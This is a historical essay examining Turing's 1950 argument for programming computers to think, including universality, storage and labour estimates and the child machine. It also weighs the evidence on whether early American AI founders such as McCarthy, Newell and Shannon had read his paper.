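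The Manchester computer is a machine of the same type, but it has about 2 to the power of 165,000 states. To explain why the number is so large, Turing imagined a person computing with 100 sheets of paper, each with 50 lines of 30 digits. The sheets hold 150,000 digits, so there are 10 to the power of 150,000 ways to fill them, about as many as the states of three Manchester machines put together. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-two logarithm of its number of states, which is the number of binary digits it can hold. The wheel has a capacity of about 1.6 and the Manchester machine about 165,000. A few lines later he added up the capacities of the Manchester machine's parts and got 174,380, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.

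### One computer for every job

A digital computer can easily imitate the wheel. A programmer puts the table into the store. Each second, the program reads the lever, looks up the wheel's next position, records it and prints whether the lamp is lit. Someone who saw only the printed results could not tell the computer from the wheel. To imitate a different machine, the programmer changes the table but not the computer. Turing called digital computers universal because they can imitate any discrete-state machine, if they have enough storage and work fast enough.

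A digital computer can imitate any machine that has a limited number of states by looking up in a table what the machine does next. Proving this does not require the full argument of Turing's 1936 paper.

But the proof assumes that somebody has the table. The wheel's table has six entries for the next position. A table for the Manchester machine would need at least one for each of its states, far more than anyone could write down. In practice, a computer can imitate a machine of that size only if a programmer knows a much shorter description of how it works. In a letter of 11 June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves reproduces, Turing wrote that under one simple technique the imitating machine would grow exponentially with the size of the machine it imitated. He thought her methods could probably reduce this to a constant multiple of that size.

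Because digital computers are universal, Turing could reduce his question to whether a single computer with enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program could play the imitation game well. The reduction is strictly valid, because if any other discrete-state machine can play well, the computer can play equally well by imitating it. Engineers therefore do not have to search among rival designs. In 1948 Turing had written that "the office work of 'programming'" replaces the problem of building different machines for different jobs.

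He had used the same argument two years earlier in a letter to Ashby, the psychiatrist who built the homeostat, who was then planning a special machine. Copeland (2004) prints the letter in *The Essential Turing*, and Gonçalves dates it to around 19 November 1946. Turing wrote that although the brain may change its circuits by growing new nerve fibres, the ACE could model this by changing only the data in its memory, with no change to its construction. At worst, it would run slightly slower than a machine built for the purpose. He told Ashby that he would be "well advised" to do his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine".

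In his letter to Ashby, Turing makes a very clear case for programming a computer, based only on the machine's universality. It was poor practical advice in 1946, since the ACE did not exist and even the cut-down version did not run until 1950. Ashby instead built a special-purpose machine, the homeostat.

### From discrete machines to brains

Universality does not establish which machines are intelligent, so Turing also needed the brain, or at least its conversation, to be something that a discrete-state machine could imitate. This was a conjecture, and he became more cautious about it. In the 1948 report he classed the brain as probably a continuous machine but "very similar to much discrete machinery", and he saw every reason to believe that it could have been discrete without losing anything essential. In 1950 he wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine".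 The universality theorem therefore does not apply to it directly, so he had to argue that an interrogator could not detect the difference, using the differential analyser as an example.

Turing's comparison of the mind to an onion does not fill this gap in his argument either. In this comparison, we explain one operation of the mind mechanically, decide that it is not the real mind, and strip it off like a skin, but then find another skin underneath. If we eventually reach a skin with nothing in it, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing did not claim that we would reach such a skin, and he added that even a wholly mechanical mind would not be a discrete-state machine.

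Turing was most open about his assumptions in a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, whose text Copeland also prints. He argued that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed digital computer will behave like a brain, but he acknowledged that people could quite reasonably challenge this. For the argument to hold, it must be possible in principle to predict the brain's behaviour by calculation, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. The computer must also have enough storage and speed, and someone must write the program. Turing compared writing the program to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and not knowing what to write.

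Eddington's point is a weaker objection than it seems, because the computer, as with the differential analyser, has to give only the right sort of answer, and a random element could make it as unpredictable as a person. The missing program is a more serious problem, because universality provides no method for finding it. When Turing wrote to Worsley about random samples of a neural network's behaviour, he also acknowledged the possibility that people will one day have enough storage but "just won't find an appropriate programme".

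If any discrete device worked, a programmer who understood it could reproduce it on a digital computer. This universality is a good reason to program a computer instead of building a special device, but a much weaker reason to expect that anyone will succeed.

### A billion digits

Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", so he tried to estimate how much programming it would take, starting from storage. The table lists his figures from 1947 to 1950.

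| What Turing was measuring | Storage in binary digits |
|---|---|
| The three-position wheel | About 1.6 |
| The Manchester Baby in July 1948 | 1,100 |
| The Manchester machine in 1950 | About 165,000 |
| The main memory planned for the ACE in 1947 | About 200,000 |
| A store that engineers could build with the techniques of 1950 | 10⁷ |
| Enough to play the imitation game well | 10⁹ |
| The *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10⁹ |
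| The human brain | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ |

Turing favoured the lower estimates of the brain's storage capacity. He believed that the brain uses most of this capacity to retain visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking. He therefore said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ binary digits, "at any rate against a blind man". This figure was a guess, since estimates of the brain's capacity differed by a factor of 100,000 and nobody had measured how much of that capacity a conversation uses.

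Turing was more confident about speed. Parts of the computers of 1950 worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so he thought engineers probably did not need to make the machines any faster. However, this comparison leaves out the fact that a great many nerve cells work at the same time, while those computers carried out instructions one after another.

By January 1952 Turing sounded less sure. In a BBC discussion, Max Newman said that he could write a routine in an hour or two to analyse every possible variation in chess, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty".

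Turing based his estimate of the labour on his estimate of the storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that at that rate about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

Turing's arithmetic is right if he meant binary digits and nobody takes a day off. Sixty people who each write 1,000 digits a day, 365 days a year, produce 1,095 million digits in fifty years, slightly more than 10⁹. With 250 working days a year, the total falls to 750 million. One programmer working every day would need more than 2,700 years to write 10⁹ digits. The estimate also depends on handwritten instructions filling the entire store and on the programmers knowing what to write. Turing concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

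### The child machine

Turing wrote that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He therefore suggested programming a computer to simulate a child's mind and then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If that is right, programmers have to write only a short program, and teaching supplies most of the billion digits. Turing assumed that the teaching would take about as much work as for a human child. Even twenty years of full-time teaching would be far less than the 3,000 years of labour in his other plan.

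Turing's plan to program a child's mind and then educate it depends on his comparison of a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. He called it a hope that the brain contains so little mechanism, and he gave no evidence for it. If evolution has already given a baby's brain complicated mechanisms, a child's mind might be nearly as hard to program as an adult's.

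Turing did not expect the first child machine to be good. An experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to correct it, instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

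The machine's education would have to differ from a normal child's. A machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, and it could not go to school "without the other children making excessive fun of it". But Helen Keller had been educated despite losing her sight and hearing in infancy, so Turing thought a machine could be taught as long as teacher and pupil could communicate with each other by some means.

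One way to teach the machine is by reward and punishment. Turing defined a punishment signal as one that makes the machine less likely to repeat what it has just done, and a reward signal as one that makes it more likely to. Neither definition requires the machine to feel anything. He reported that he had taught one such child machine a few things, but that his method was "too unorthodox" for the experiment to count as a real success. In an introduction to the paper, Copeland suggests that Turing meant the paper-and-pencil experiments in his 1948 report.

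Turing pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of those signals. A child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. At one signal a second, day and night, a teacher would need almost 32 years to deliver the 10⁹ binary digits in Turing's storage estimate. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in a symbolic language, and would then do most of the teaching in that language.

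Turing left open how complicated the child machine should be. The experimenter might make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logic. With logic built in, definitions and propositions would take up most of the machine's store, and each proposition would have a status, such as well-established fact, conjecture, or statement by an authority.

Turing described how such a machine could act on what it was told. The teacher says, "Do your homework now," and the machine records as a well-established fact that the teacher said this. It also has on record that everything the teacher says is true, so it infers that "Do your homework now" is itself well established. The machine is built to carry out any command with this status, so it starts its homework.

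Logic alone would not make the machine a good reasoner, because logic permits a very large number of inferences at each step. Turing wrote that the choice among them makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The machine would need further rules for choosing, some of which it might learn from its teacher and others from experience. Such a machine would start with far more built in than one resembling a blank notebook, and Turing did not say which of the two he preferred.

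Turing discussed the apparent paradox that a computer can change its rules even though it always follows its program. He answered that learning changes only temporary, less ambitious rules, while the basic rules of operation stay the same. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because Congress can change ordinary laws without changing the procedure for making them.

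The child machine is also Turing's main answer to Lady Lovelace. Its teacher will often have very little idea of what is going on inside it, whereas a programmer doing an ordinary calculation tries to have a clear picture of the machine at every moment. In the 1951 broadcast he compared the programmer to someone who plants a seed, which grows whether or not that person understands germination. This is a good reply to Hartree, because it shows that someone can give a machine its orders without knowing their consequences. But in 1950 the idea was still unproven, since nobody had taught a machine enough for it to show any originality.

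Turing also recommended a random element. He thought of learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he illustrated the search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random.

Turing illustrated random search with the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, but the example favors orderly search. The only answer is 81. An orderly search starting at 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing without a record of past guesses takes about 149 tries on average. Random search looks better when there are many answers and an orderly search might first have to cross an enormous stretch with none. Turing believed that learning was a problem of this kind. He added that evolution also searches at random and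 cannot keep track of the genetic combinations it has tried.

### Chess or English

Turing hoped that machines would eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", but found it hard to decide where to begin. Many people, he wrote, would start with a very abstract activity, such as chess. Others might give the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing things out and naming them, as with a child. He did not know which approach was right and thought that people should try both.

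Chess was much easier to start on, because a programmer can state its rules completely and the machine needs no eyes or ears. The plan to teach English is closer to the child machine, but it needed sense organs, which Turing had just treated as optional when he mentioned Helen Keller. In 1948 he had put language learning aside because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and on being able to move about.

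### The lecture of 1947 and the report of 1948

Turing had worked out much of the argument before 1950. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) described the ACE to the London Mathematical Society as a practical version of his universal machine. According to Copeland, this is the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

Turing told the mathematicians that the ACE's memory would probably be comparable with a minnow's, and that storage mattered more than speed. He then imagined a machine that altered its own instructions beyond recognition and gave better results than its programmers had foreseen. It would be like a pupil who had learned much from his master but "added much more by his own work". He thought a few million digits of memory might be enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess. He also mentioned that Shannon had told him of winning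 chess games by following rules of thumb, so by February 1947 he was already in touch with one of the American founders about chess. The lecture did not include the imitation game or the child machine, but Turing did say that a machine, like a mathematician, would need training and contact with human beings.

Turing developed the idea of training during a year's leave in Cambridge, and in the summer of 1948 he wrote it up for the National Physical Laboratory as "Intelligent Machinery". Much of the report is about what he called unorganised machines, networks of simple units connected largely at random. Each unit has two inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. In one type of network, a trainer can stop some connections from carrying information. Turing suggested that a baby's cortex is an unorganised machine that training organises. He claimed to have a proof that a large enough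 network of this type could become a universal machine with limited storage. The proof is lost, and Copeland points out that the connections need a small fix before such networks can do everything Turing claimed.

Turing planned to simulate these networks on a digital computer rather than build them as special hardware, so they were not an alternative to the computer route. He would let them run and break in from time to time, like an "inspector of schools", to see what progress they had made. He had no computer to use when he wrote the report, and he seems never to have carried out the plan.

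The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, called the report a "schoolboy's essay" and thought it unsuitable for publication. It first appeared in 1968, in a collection of papers on cybernetics, and again in 1969 in *Machine Intelligence 5*, which wrongly dated it to September 1947. The lecture first appeared in print in 1986, and the 1951 and 1952 broadcasts in 1999.

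The delay had consequences in America. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley of MIT ran the first computer simulations of neural networks and trained the networks to recognise simple patterns. According to Copeland, they knew nothing of Turing's earlier work on the subject. As far as Gonçalves could establish, no American book reprinted the 1950 paper until the anthology *The World of Mathematics* came out in January 1956. Before then, Americans who wanted to read Turing's full case for programming a computer to think usually had to find it in *Mind*.

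## What the founders remembered

John McCarthy thought that few Americans had found Turing's paper in *Mind*. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Kyoto Prize in November 1988, McCarthy (1989) recalled that neither he nor the other contributors to *Automata Studies* had yet seen that stored-program computers were "the right vehicle for developing artificial intelligence". Turing had seen this before them, but his paper was in a philosophy journal, and McCarthy thought it did not become well known until *The World of Mathematics* reprinted it in 1956. McCarthy said that he "had to come to the idea independently", and that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did too.

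McCarthy could speak from experience about how he had come to the idea, but he was reporting on other people when he discussed Newell and Simon, and making a historical judgement when he discussed the paper's fame.

### Where the claim comes from

A stronger claim is that the early American AI researchers had not read the paper at all. No known first-hand source supports this, and McCarthy did not go that far in Kyoto. A paper that is not well known can still have readers. Someone can also read a paper early and take nothing from it, or read it only after reaching the same idea independently.

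McCarthy came closest to the stronger claim in his notes for the lecture. In *My Philosophy of Research in Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from September 1988, McCarthy (1988) wrote, "Turing had the right idea, but I didn't know about that." The sentence appears in a bare outline, just below the word "Hixon", which refers to the 1948 symposium where he became interested in machine intelligence. If he meant that he did not know Turing's idea in 1948, the remark has no bearing on the *Mind* paper, which did not exist yet. If he meant the years up to 1955, when he took up computers, he was saying that he had missed Turing's argument while it was in print. The finished lecture supports the second reading, because in it he mentioned the 1950 paper and immediately said that he had to come to the idea independently.

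McCarthy said nothing like this in his statements from the year before. In January 1987 he prepared answers for an interview, *AI: The Second Wave*. The interviewer called him the father of AI, and he replied that "paternity is uncertain" and that Turing, Newell and Minsky were "also paying child support". The next question began with Turing's 1950 article, but McCarthy answered it without discussing the article. That April, in *The Dartmouth Conference*, he named Turing's paper as the first proposal to use stored-program computers for AI, but did not mention whether any American had known of it. Among these accounts, the first in which he wrote that he had not known Turing's idea came 33 years after his summer at IBM.

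McCarthy credited Turing again in 2006, when he said that Turing and John von Neumann might have played important roles at Dartmouth if Turing had not died and von Neumann had not been ill. He was more cautious when writing for the general public, saying only that Turing "may have been the first" to decide that programming computers was a better approach than building machines. He also mentioned Turing's 1947 lecture there. Since that lecture was not published until 1986, he probably learned of it late. His later confidence that Turing came first is therefore a poor guide to what he knew about Turing in the 1950s.

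### The Hixon Symposium

McCarthy's memory of the Hixon Symposium is one of the few of his recollections that can be checked against a record. He went to some of the sessions of the meeting, which was on "Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior". The speakers included von Neumann, Warren McCulloch and several famous psychologists, among them Wolfgang Köhler, and there was much interest in comparing the brain with the new electronic computers. McCarthy came away wanting to work on intelligent machines, and for forty years he supposed that the speakers had discussed how to make them.

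McCarthy then reread the proceedings for his Kyoto lecture and found no such discussion. Von Neumann had talked about how to make a reliable machine out of unreliable parts and how a machine might reproduce itself, but not about programming a computer to behave intelligently. McCarthy told his audience that his memory "was incorrect".

McCarthy was less definite later. In 2006 he wrote that the idea of intelligent programs was not in the proceedings but "might have been discussed". That is possible, since printed proceedings leave out informal conversation. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he again told his interviewer, Nils Nilsson, that the proceedings contained no hint of using computers to behave intelligently, "but it was what gave me the idea". Nilsson repeated the story of the symposium in his memoir of McCarthy, but he had presumably heard it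 from McCarthy, so his account is not independent evidence.

The 2007 version is hard to reconcile with the Kyoto lecture, in which McCarthy said he began thinking about AI in 1948 but did not think about programming computers. Perhaps the symposium gave him the ambition, and he later misremembered that ambition as involving computers from the start. The Kyoto version deserves more trust because he had just checked the proceedings and because it matches the research he did next.

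He did know by then that people could program computers. In 2007 he recalled going to a few lectures in 1948 on programming a machine that nobody had built yet. He wrote a program, but when he learned to program properly in 1955 he realised it would not have worked. He did not connect programming with intelligence, and he spent the next few years on two ideas he came to regard as "blind alleys".

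The first was his scheme of two connected automata, one for a brain and one for its environment. The brain does not know which environment it is in, so McCarthy imagined a collection of possible environments and gave each one a probability. He then measured the brain's uncertainty with entropy, the central quantity in Shannon's information theory. As the brain interacts with its environment, its own state comes to depend partly on which environment it is in, and its uncertainty falls. The reduction measures how much it has learned. With eight equally likely environments, for example, the uncertainty is three bits. If the brain's state later narrows them to two, one bit is left, so the brain has learned two bits. McCarthy gave up on the scheme because he could not see how to express a particular fact about the world as a set of probabilities over whole environments.

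The second idea came from his summer with Shannon at Bell Laboratories in 1952. McCarthy proposed that a problem is well defined if there is a method for testing any possible solution. A Turing machine can carry out the test, so solving the problem means working backwards from the machine's output to an input that produces it. If the machine multiplies two whole numbers, the problem might be to find a pair other than 1 and 91 whose product is 91, and the answer is 7 and 13. McCarthy still liked this definition in 1988, but he thought that it too failed to represent what people know about the world.

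Neither idea required him to write a program. This supports his story, since a young mathematician who had read Turing's case for programming and believed it would probably have tried something else. But he may have read it and not been convinced. He was also using Turing's 1936 machine in his own research, and Shannon, his host that summer, had been in touch with Turing about chess by February 1947. Someone at Bell Laboratories had very likely mentioned Turing's views on thinking machines to him.

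McCarthy had learned of the imitation game by the time *Automata Studies* came out in 1956, since he and Shannon discussed it in their preface. His account is right only if he turned to computers before he learned of Turing's case for them. In Kyoto he did not say when he first read the paper.

McCarthy's explanation of how he came to computers does not involve Turing. IBM was giving MIT a computer, the 704, to share with other New England colleges, and McCarthy was Dartmouth's representative. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM met him while touring these colleges and hired him for the summer of 1955. At IBM, McCarthy learned to program another machine, the 702, and by his account this turned his thinking about AI towards writing intelligent programs. He told the story in much the same way in 1987 and 1988. It accounts for his change of mind without Turing's paper, but doesn't show that he had never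 seen the paper.

### Newell and Simon

Newell also remembered a specific occasion other than reading Turing. Oliver Selfridge came to the RAND Corporation to talk about a program that he and G. P. Dinneen were developing to recognise patterns. *In Pursuit of Mind*, Laird and Rosenbloom's 1992 review of Newell's research, dates the talk to a Friday afternoon in mid-November 1954. In a third-person autobiographical sketch from 1986, Newell recalled that it was "instantly clear" to him that people could build far more complex intelligent systems than anyone had yet made, and that "they would be programmed on digital computers". He called this a conversion experience.

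Laird and Rosenbloom also describe what had prepared him for it. Newell and the RAND programmer J. C. Shaw had used an IBM calculator to print simulated radar maps, which taught them that such machines could handle symbols as well as numbers. Simon learned the same lesson from seeing their program. Newell and his partners knew of Shannon's work on chess, and in 1952 or 1953 Simon had added an appendix to a RAND report about a program that would play chess using rules of thumb. During a drive to some air exercises in the summer of 1954, Newell and Simon talked at length about programming a computer to solve problems as people do.

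This history is fuller than McCarthy's and depends less on Turing. Before Selfridge's talk, Newell had worked with programmed machines for some time, and Simon had considered programming one to play chess. Shaw told the writer Pamela McCorduck that he saw AI as a way to go beyond the limits of operations research, the mathematical planning of military and industrial operations.

Only one biographer directly addresses whether Newell knew Turing's argument. In the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, Piccinini lists the new ideas about minds and machines that were circulating in the early 1950s. The list includes Turing's 1950 argument that people could program computers to behave as intelligently as humans, but Piccinini adds in brackets that "Newell did not learn of this until much later".

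Piccinini gives no source for this remark and does not say how much later he means. He wrote the entry more than a decade after Newell's death in 1992, so Newell could not have corrected it. The entry's bibliography includes the collection of Newell's papers at Carnegie Mellon University, Laird and Rosenbloom's article and a memoir by Simon. The remark may come from one of these, or Piccinini may have inferred it from Newell's story about Selfridge. Until someone finds its source, it is weak evidence, though it agrees with McCarthy's statement that Newell and Simon reached the idea on their own.

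McCarthy's statement may not be much stronger evidence. In July 1988, a few months before the Kyoto lecture, he drafted a message asking Newell about the history of AI's institutions, so he could have heard from Newell how he came to computers. But in Kyoto McCarthy didn't say what his claim about Newell and Simon was based on, and he may have assumed that they had missed Turing's paper because he had missed it himself.

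Newell and Simon certainly knew the paper by 1975, when they received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In their lecture, which Normand reads aloud and discusses in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they quoted the paper's closing sentence, about seeing only a short distance ahead but seeing plenty there to do. They added that many of the things Turing had seen in 1950 had since been done. The lecture doesn't show how long they had known the paper, and it came almost twenty years after the Logic Theorist. People who accept a prize named after Turing have an obvious reason to look up his most famous paper, even for the first time.

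None of these accounts includes Simon's own statement of when he first read Turing. Haigh reports that Simon first encountered computers through Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains*, which suggests a starting point other than Turing, but Simon could have read both.

There is even less evidence about Minsky. McCarthy remembered him as "independently interested" in what became AI, and described his 1954 thesis as being about AI "but not about using computers". Both remarks are about Minsky's work and leave open what he had read. In Kyoto, McCarthy did not name him among the people who had independently arrived at the idea of pursuing AI with computers. Minsky's machine of simulated nerve cells shows that he was trying another approach in 1950, but he could have continued with it after reading Turing, who was also interested in networks of simple units.

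### How far to trust the memories

McCarthy made several small errors. He dated his first interest in AI to 1949 in *The Dartmouth Conference*, but to September 1948 everywhere else. In Kyoto he said that engineers finished the first stored-program computer the year after the symposium, but the Manchester Baby had run three months before the symposium. He also called the editor of *The World of Mathematics* Edward Newman instead of James Newman. The official printed version of the lecture, McCarthy (1992), also gets the name wrong.

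McCarthy's memory of who signed the Dartmouth proposal shows how a guess can later be remembered as fact. In 1987 he wrote that Minsky, Rochester, Shannon "and (I believe) Selfridge" had agreed to sign it with him. In Kyoto the next year he included Selfridge without the "I believe". Selfridge was not one of the four authors, and by 2006 McCarthy had the list right.

These mistakes hardly affect the main outline of his story, and there is no reason to doubt that he learned to program at IBM in 1955. But he was wrong about what he came across first and when, which is the kind of detail needed to tell whether he had read Turing by then.

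McCarthy also spoke too broadly about the contributors to *Automata Studies*. One of them, Shannon, had published a plan in 1950 for programming a general-purpose computer to play chess. Another, W. Ross Ashby, had ignored Turing's advice to use the ACE, so he had heard of the computer route even if it may not have been "apparent" to him. McCarthy was probably attributing his own state of mind to his colleagues.

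Newell (1983) warned that nobody had yet written an objective history of AI. He pointed out that science gives its main rewards for discovery and invention, so scientists naturally tell its history in terms of who discovered or invented what. Until historians did better, people would have to rely on prefaces, citations and acknowledgements, which he called a web that scientists weave in a "self-conscious attempt" to make their science look coherent.

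McCarthy had something to gain from saying that he had reached the idea independently, because it left him some of the credit. Yet he gave Turing priority when he could easily have left him out. He also had a reason to say that Turing had inspired him, because he wanted to keep AI apart from cybernetics and Turing was a useful ancestor. In his notes for Kyoto he wrote "Turing si, Wiener and von Neumann no!" and argued that, of the older generation, only Turing had proposed the line of research that had produced AI's results so far. McCarthy still denied that Turing had inspired him, which makes the denial more believable, at least as a report of what he remembered.

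His memory may still be wrong. For forty years he was sure that the speakers at the Hixon Symposium had discussed intelligent computers, but the proceedings contain nothing about it. He could likewise have read Turing's paper in the early 1950s, when he had no computer to try it on, and forgotten it, though there is no sign that this happened. His testimony is therefore better evidence that he did not knowingly get the idea of using computers to pursue intelligence from Turing than that he had never read him.

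At Stanford, Newell took every course that the mathematician George Polya taught. Polya's subject was heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use to solve problems, which later became central to Newell's own programs. Yet Laird and Rosenbloom point out that the early work on the Logic Theorist and its successor, the General Problem Solver, contains no reference to Polya. Looking back in 1983, Newell suspected that Polya had influenced him without his noticing. Since several courses with a teacher he admired went unmentioned in his early papers, a single article in *Mind* could also have influenced him without being mentioned.

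## What the documents of the 1950s show

As McCarthy remembered it, the American founders came to computers without Turing's paper. Letters and articles from the 1950s mostly fit his memory, but they show that Claude Shannon knew of the paper by 1953 and that McCarthy had put his name to a criticism of it by 1956.

### Shannon and Turing

Shannon had known Turing since the war. Turing came to the United States in November 1942 to inspect secret communications equipment, and his work took him to Bell Laboratories in New York. According to *Turing*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, the two men met every day for tea in the cafeteria. They avoided discussing codes and talked about how the brain works and whether a machine could do the same things. In 1977 Shannon recalled that they had both expected a computer to equal the human brain within 10 or 15 years. He also remembered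 ENIAC as existing in 1942, three years before it did, so he may have mixed up conversations from different years.

These talks make it hard to tell what Shannon took from the 1950 paper. He had heard Turing's opinions from Turing himself years before *Mind* published them, and some of the ideas may have been Shannon's to begin with.

Turing and Shannon met again in 1950, when Shannon came to England for a conference and visited Turing's laboratory in Manchester. Gonçalves dates the visit to October, the month Turing's paper appeared, and suggests that Shannon may have taken home a separately printed copy. His source for the visit is an oral history recorded 32 years later, *Interview of Claude Shannon by Professor Robert Price* (1982).

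Shannon remembered Turing's programming. Turing was interested in chess, and he had invented an instruction to "put a pulse to the hooter", meaning a loudspeaker. If a programmer put it inside a loop, the loudspeaker clicked each time the loop ran, and the clicks ran together into a note. The programmer could tell from the pitch which loop the machine was stuck in. Shannon does not mention the *Mind* paper in the biography's account of the visit. He had an excellent opportunity to get a copy, but nobody has shown that he got one.

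### An American student in Cambridge

Letters by Anthony Oettinger, who was outside the group of founders, are much better evidence that an American read the paper soon after publication. Oettinger had just graduated from Harvard and was spending a year at the Mathematical Laboratory in Cambridge, England, supervised by Maurice Wilkes, the head of the EDSAC project. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) draws on his letters to a friend, Marilyn Tanner. Wilkes had introduced him to Turing's paper by 16 October 1951, and Oettinger told Tanner that it was "funny as hell in parts" and posed "a rather interesting problem".

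The remark about the humour is strong evidence of first-hand reading, since someone who had only heard a summary of the argument would hardly have commented on the jokes. Oettinger then spent months on EDSAC programs that could learn, often working from ten in the morning until midnight. He published the result, *Programming a digital computer to learn* (Oettinger 1952), in the British *Philosophical Magazine* that December.

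Oettinger's first program simulated shopping. It searched imaginary shops for an article and stored what it found there, so that next time it could go straight to the right one. He argued that this program could pass a version of the imitation game in which the interrogator may ask only one question, "In what shop may article *j* be found?" An interrogator who sees only the names of shops cannot tell the program from a person who has learned the same facts. Oettinger considered this a small achievement and used the restricted game to show how narrow the program was, since it did only what he had told it to do.

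Oettinger's second program started without a task. The operator typed a number as a stimulus, the program answered with another number, and the operator entered a third to express approval or disapproval. Approval made the same answer more likely next time, and after enough repetitions the program had something like a habit. Oettinger added random fluctuations so that the program sometimes made a mistake and could learn a new response from it. He also made its habits fade slowly if nobody reinforced them.

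This closely resembles Turing's account of reward and punishment, and Turing had also recommended a random element. But Oettinger may also have drawn on Donald MacKay, whom he visited at King's College London in February 1952 while revising the article. MacKay had published similar ideas about noise, memory and habit the year before, and Oettinger reported that MacKay was "very much interested in the same ideas as I". Oettinger's use of the imitation game certainly comes from Turing, but his learning method could come from either man, or from the psychology he was reading.

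He does not seem to have talked to Turing at any length. He planned to attend a meeting in London on 8 February where Turing was to speak, but that spring he wrote that Turing, "the man I most wanted to talk to", had pleaded guilty to charges of gross indecency. An offprint of Oettinger's article ended up with Robin Gandy, one of Turing's executors. It may have been Turing's copy, but Gandy worked in a related field and could have obtained it himself.

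Oettinger returned to Harvard for his doctorate and turned to machine translation. Minsky came back to Harvard in 1954, so Oettinger, at least, could have told him about Turing's paper, but it is not known whether they discussed it.

### The letters of 1953

On 18 May 1953 Shannon and McCarthy invited Turing by letter to contribute to *Automata Studies*. Turing replied to Shannon on 3 June. According to Gonçalves, who cites both letters, Turing declined because he had spent the last two years on "the mathematics of morphogenesis", the study of how living things develop their shapes. He expected "to get back to cybernetics very shortly", but he died about a year later.

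The exchange proves that McCarthy was in touch with Turing two years before his summer at IBM, but it is not good evidence that he knew the *Mind* paper. The editors wanted a volume about automata, and their preface describes its central subject as "the theory of Turing machines". Turing was an obvious person to invite, even for an editor who had read only his 1936 paper. Turing's use of the word "cybernetics" suggests that he expected the volume to cover brains and machines as well as mathematical logic, but McCarthy may have had a different idea of it.

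### Shannon's survey of automata

Six weeks after Turing's reply, the Institute of Radio Engineers received the manuscript of Shannon's *Computers and Automata*, a survey of machines that do something other than arithmetic. The institute published it in its *Proceedings* in October 1953. Gonçalves reports that Shannon cited the 1950 paper in it, so one of the founders knew of Turing's paper by then.

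Shannon's citation of Turing's 1950 paper is weaker evidence of what he had taken from it. In his section on Turing, Shannon explained the 1936 paper, which he called a classic. He presented universality as a mathematical result, whereas Turing in 1950 had presented it as a reason to program a computer to think.

Shannon opened with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which machines evolve like animals, and he found its "Book of the Machines" disturbingly prophetic. He may have got the reference from Turing, who had also mentioned Butler in 1950. But Shannon wrote of *rereading* the novel, and Butler often came up in these arguments. In June 1949, a priest mentioned him in a letter to *The Times*, and so did the *British Medical Journal* in an editorial.

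Shannon thought it difficult to define learning or thinking in a way that everyone would accept, so he proposed that a machine is learning if it improves over time by some measure of success. A chess machine that wins more often as it gets older, for example, is learning chess. Like Turing, Shannon replaced an argument about a word with something an observer could count. But he had just built a maze-solving mouse, and he could have thought of this through his own engineering work without reading "Computing Machinery and Intelligence."

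The article immediately before Shannon's in that issue, apparently by Wilkes, also lists Turing's *Mind* paper in its bibliography, along with Oettinger's paper. It described a conditioned-reflex program like Oettinger's and pointed out that the programmer still had to foresee, in general terms, everything the operator might teach it. The article called for a "generalized" learning program that could learn things its programmer had never thought of, and said that people could then teach a machine much as they teach a child. It said this would take entirely new ideas, and that progress was "held up" for the moment.

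So by the autumn of 1953 an American engineer could read about something very like Turing's child machine without reading his paper in *Mind*. Anyone who did so would have learned of Turing's proposal second-hand, perhaps without noticing his name.

### The preface to *Automata Studies*

In the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), Shannon and McCarthy discussed the dispute over whether machines can think and presented what they called "the Turing definition of thinking". By this definition, a machine thinks if, under agreed conditions, it can answer questions well enough that a human questioner takes it for a person for a reasonable length of time.

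In their preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), Claude Shannon and John McCarthy called Turing's definition of thinking "interesting". They liked that it was "operational", meaning that it gives a procedure for finding out whether something thinks. They added that psychologists would call it "behavioristic", because the procedure relies only on behaviour. "No metaphysical notions of consciousness, ego and the like are involved," they wrote. They thought no machine of the time could "even make a start" at meeting this rather strong criterion, but they reported Turing's speculation that within a few decades people would be able to program general-purpose computers to meet it.

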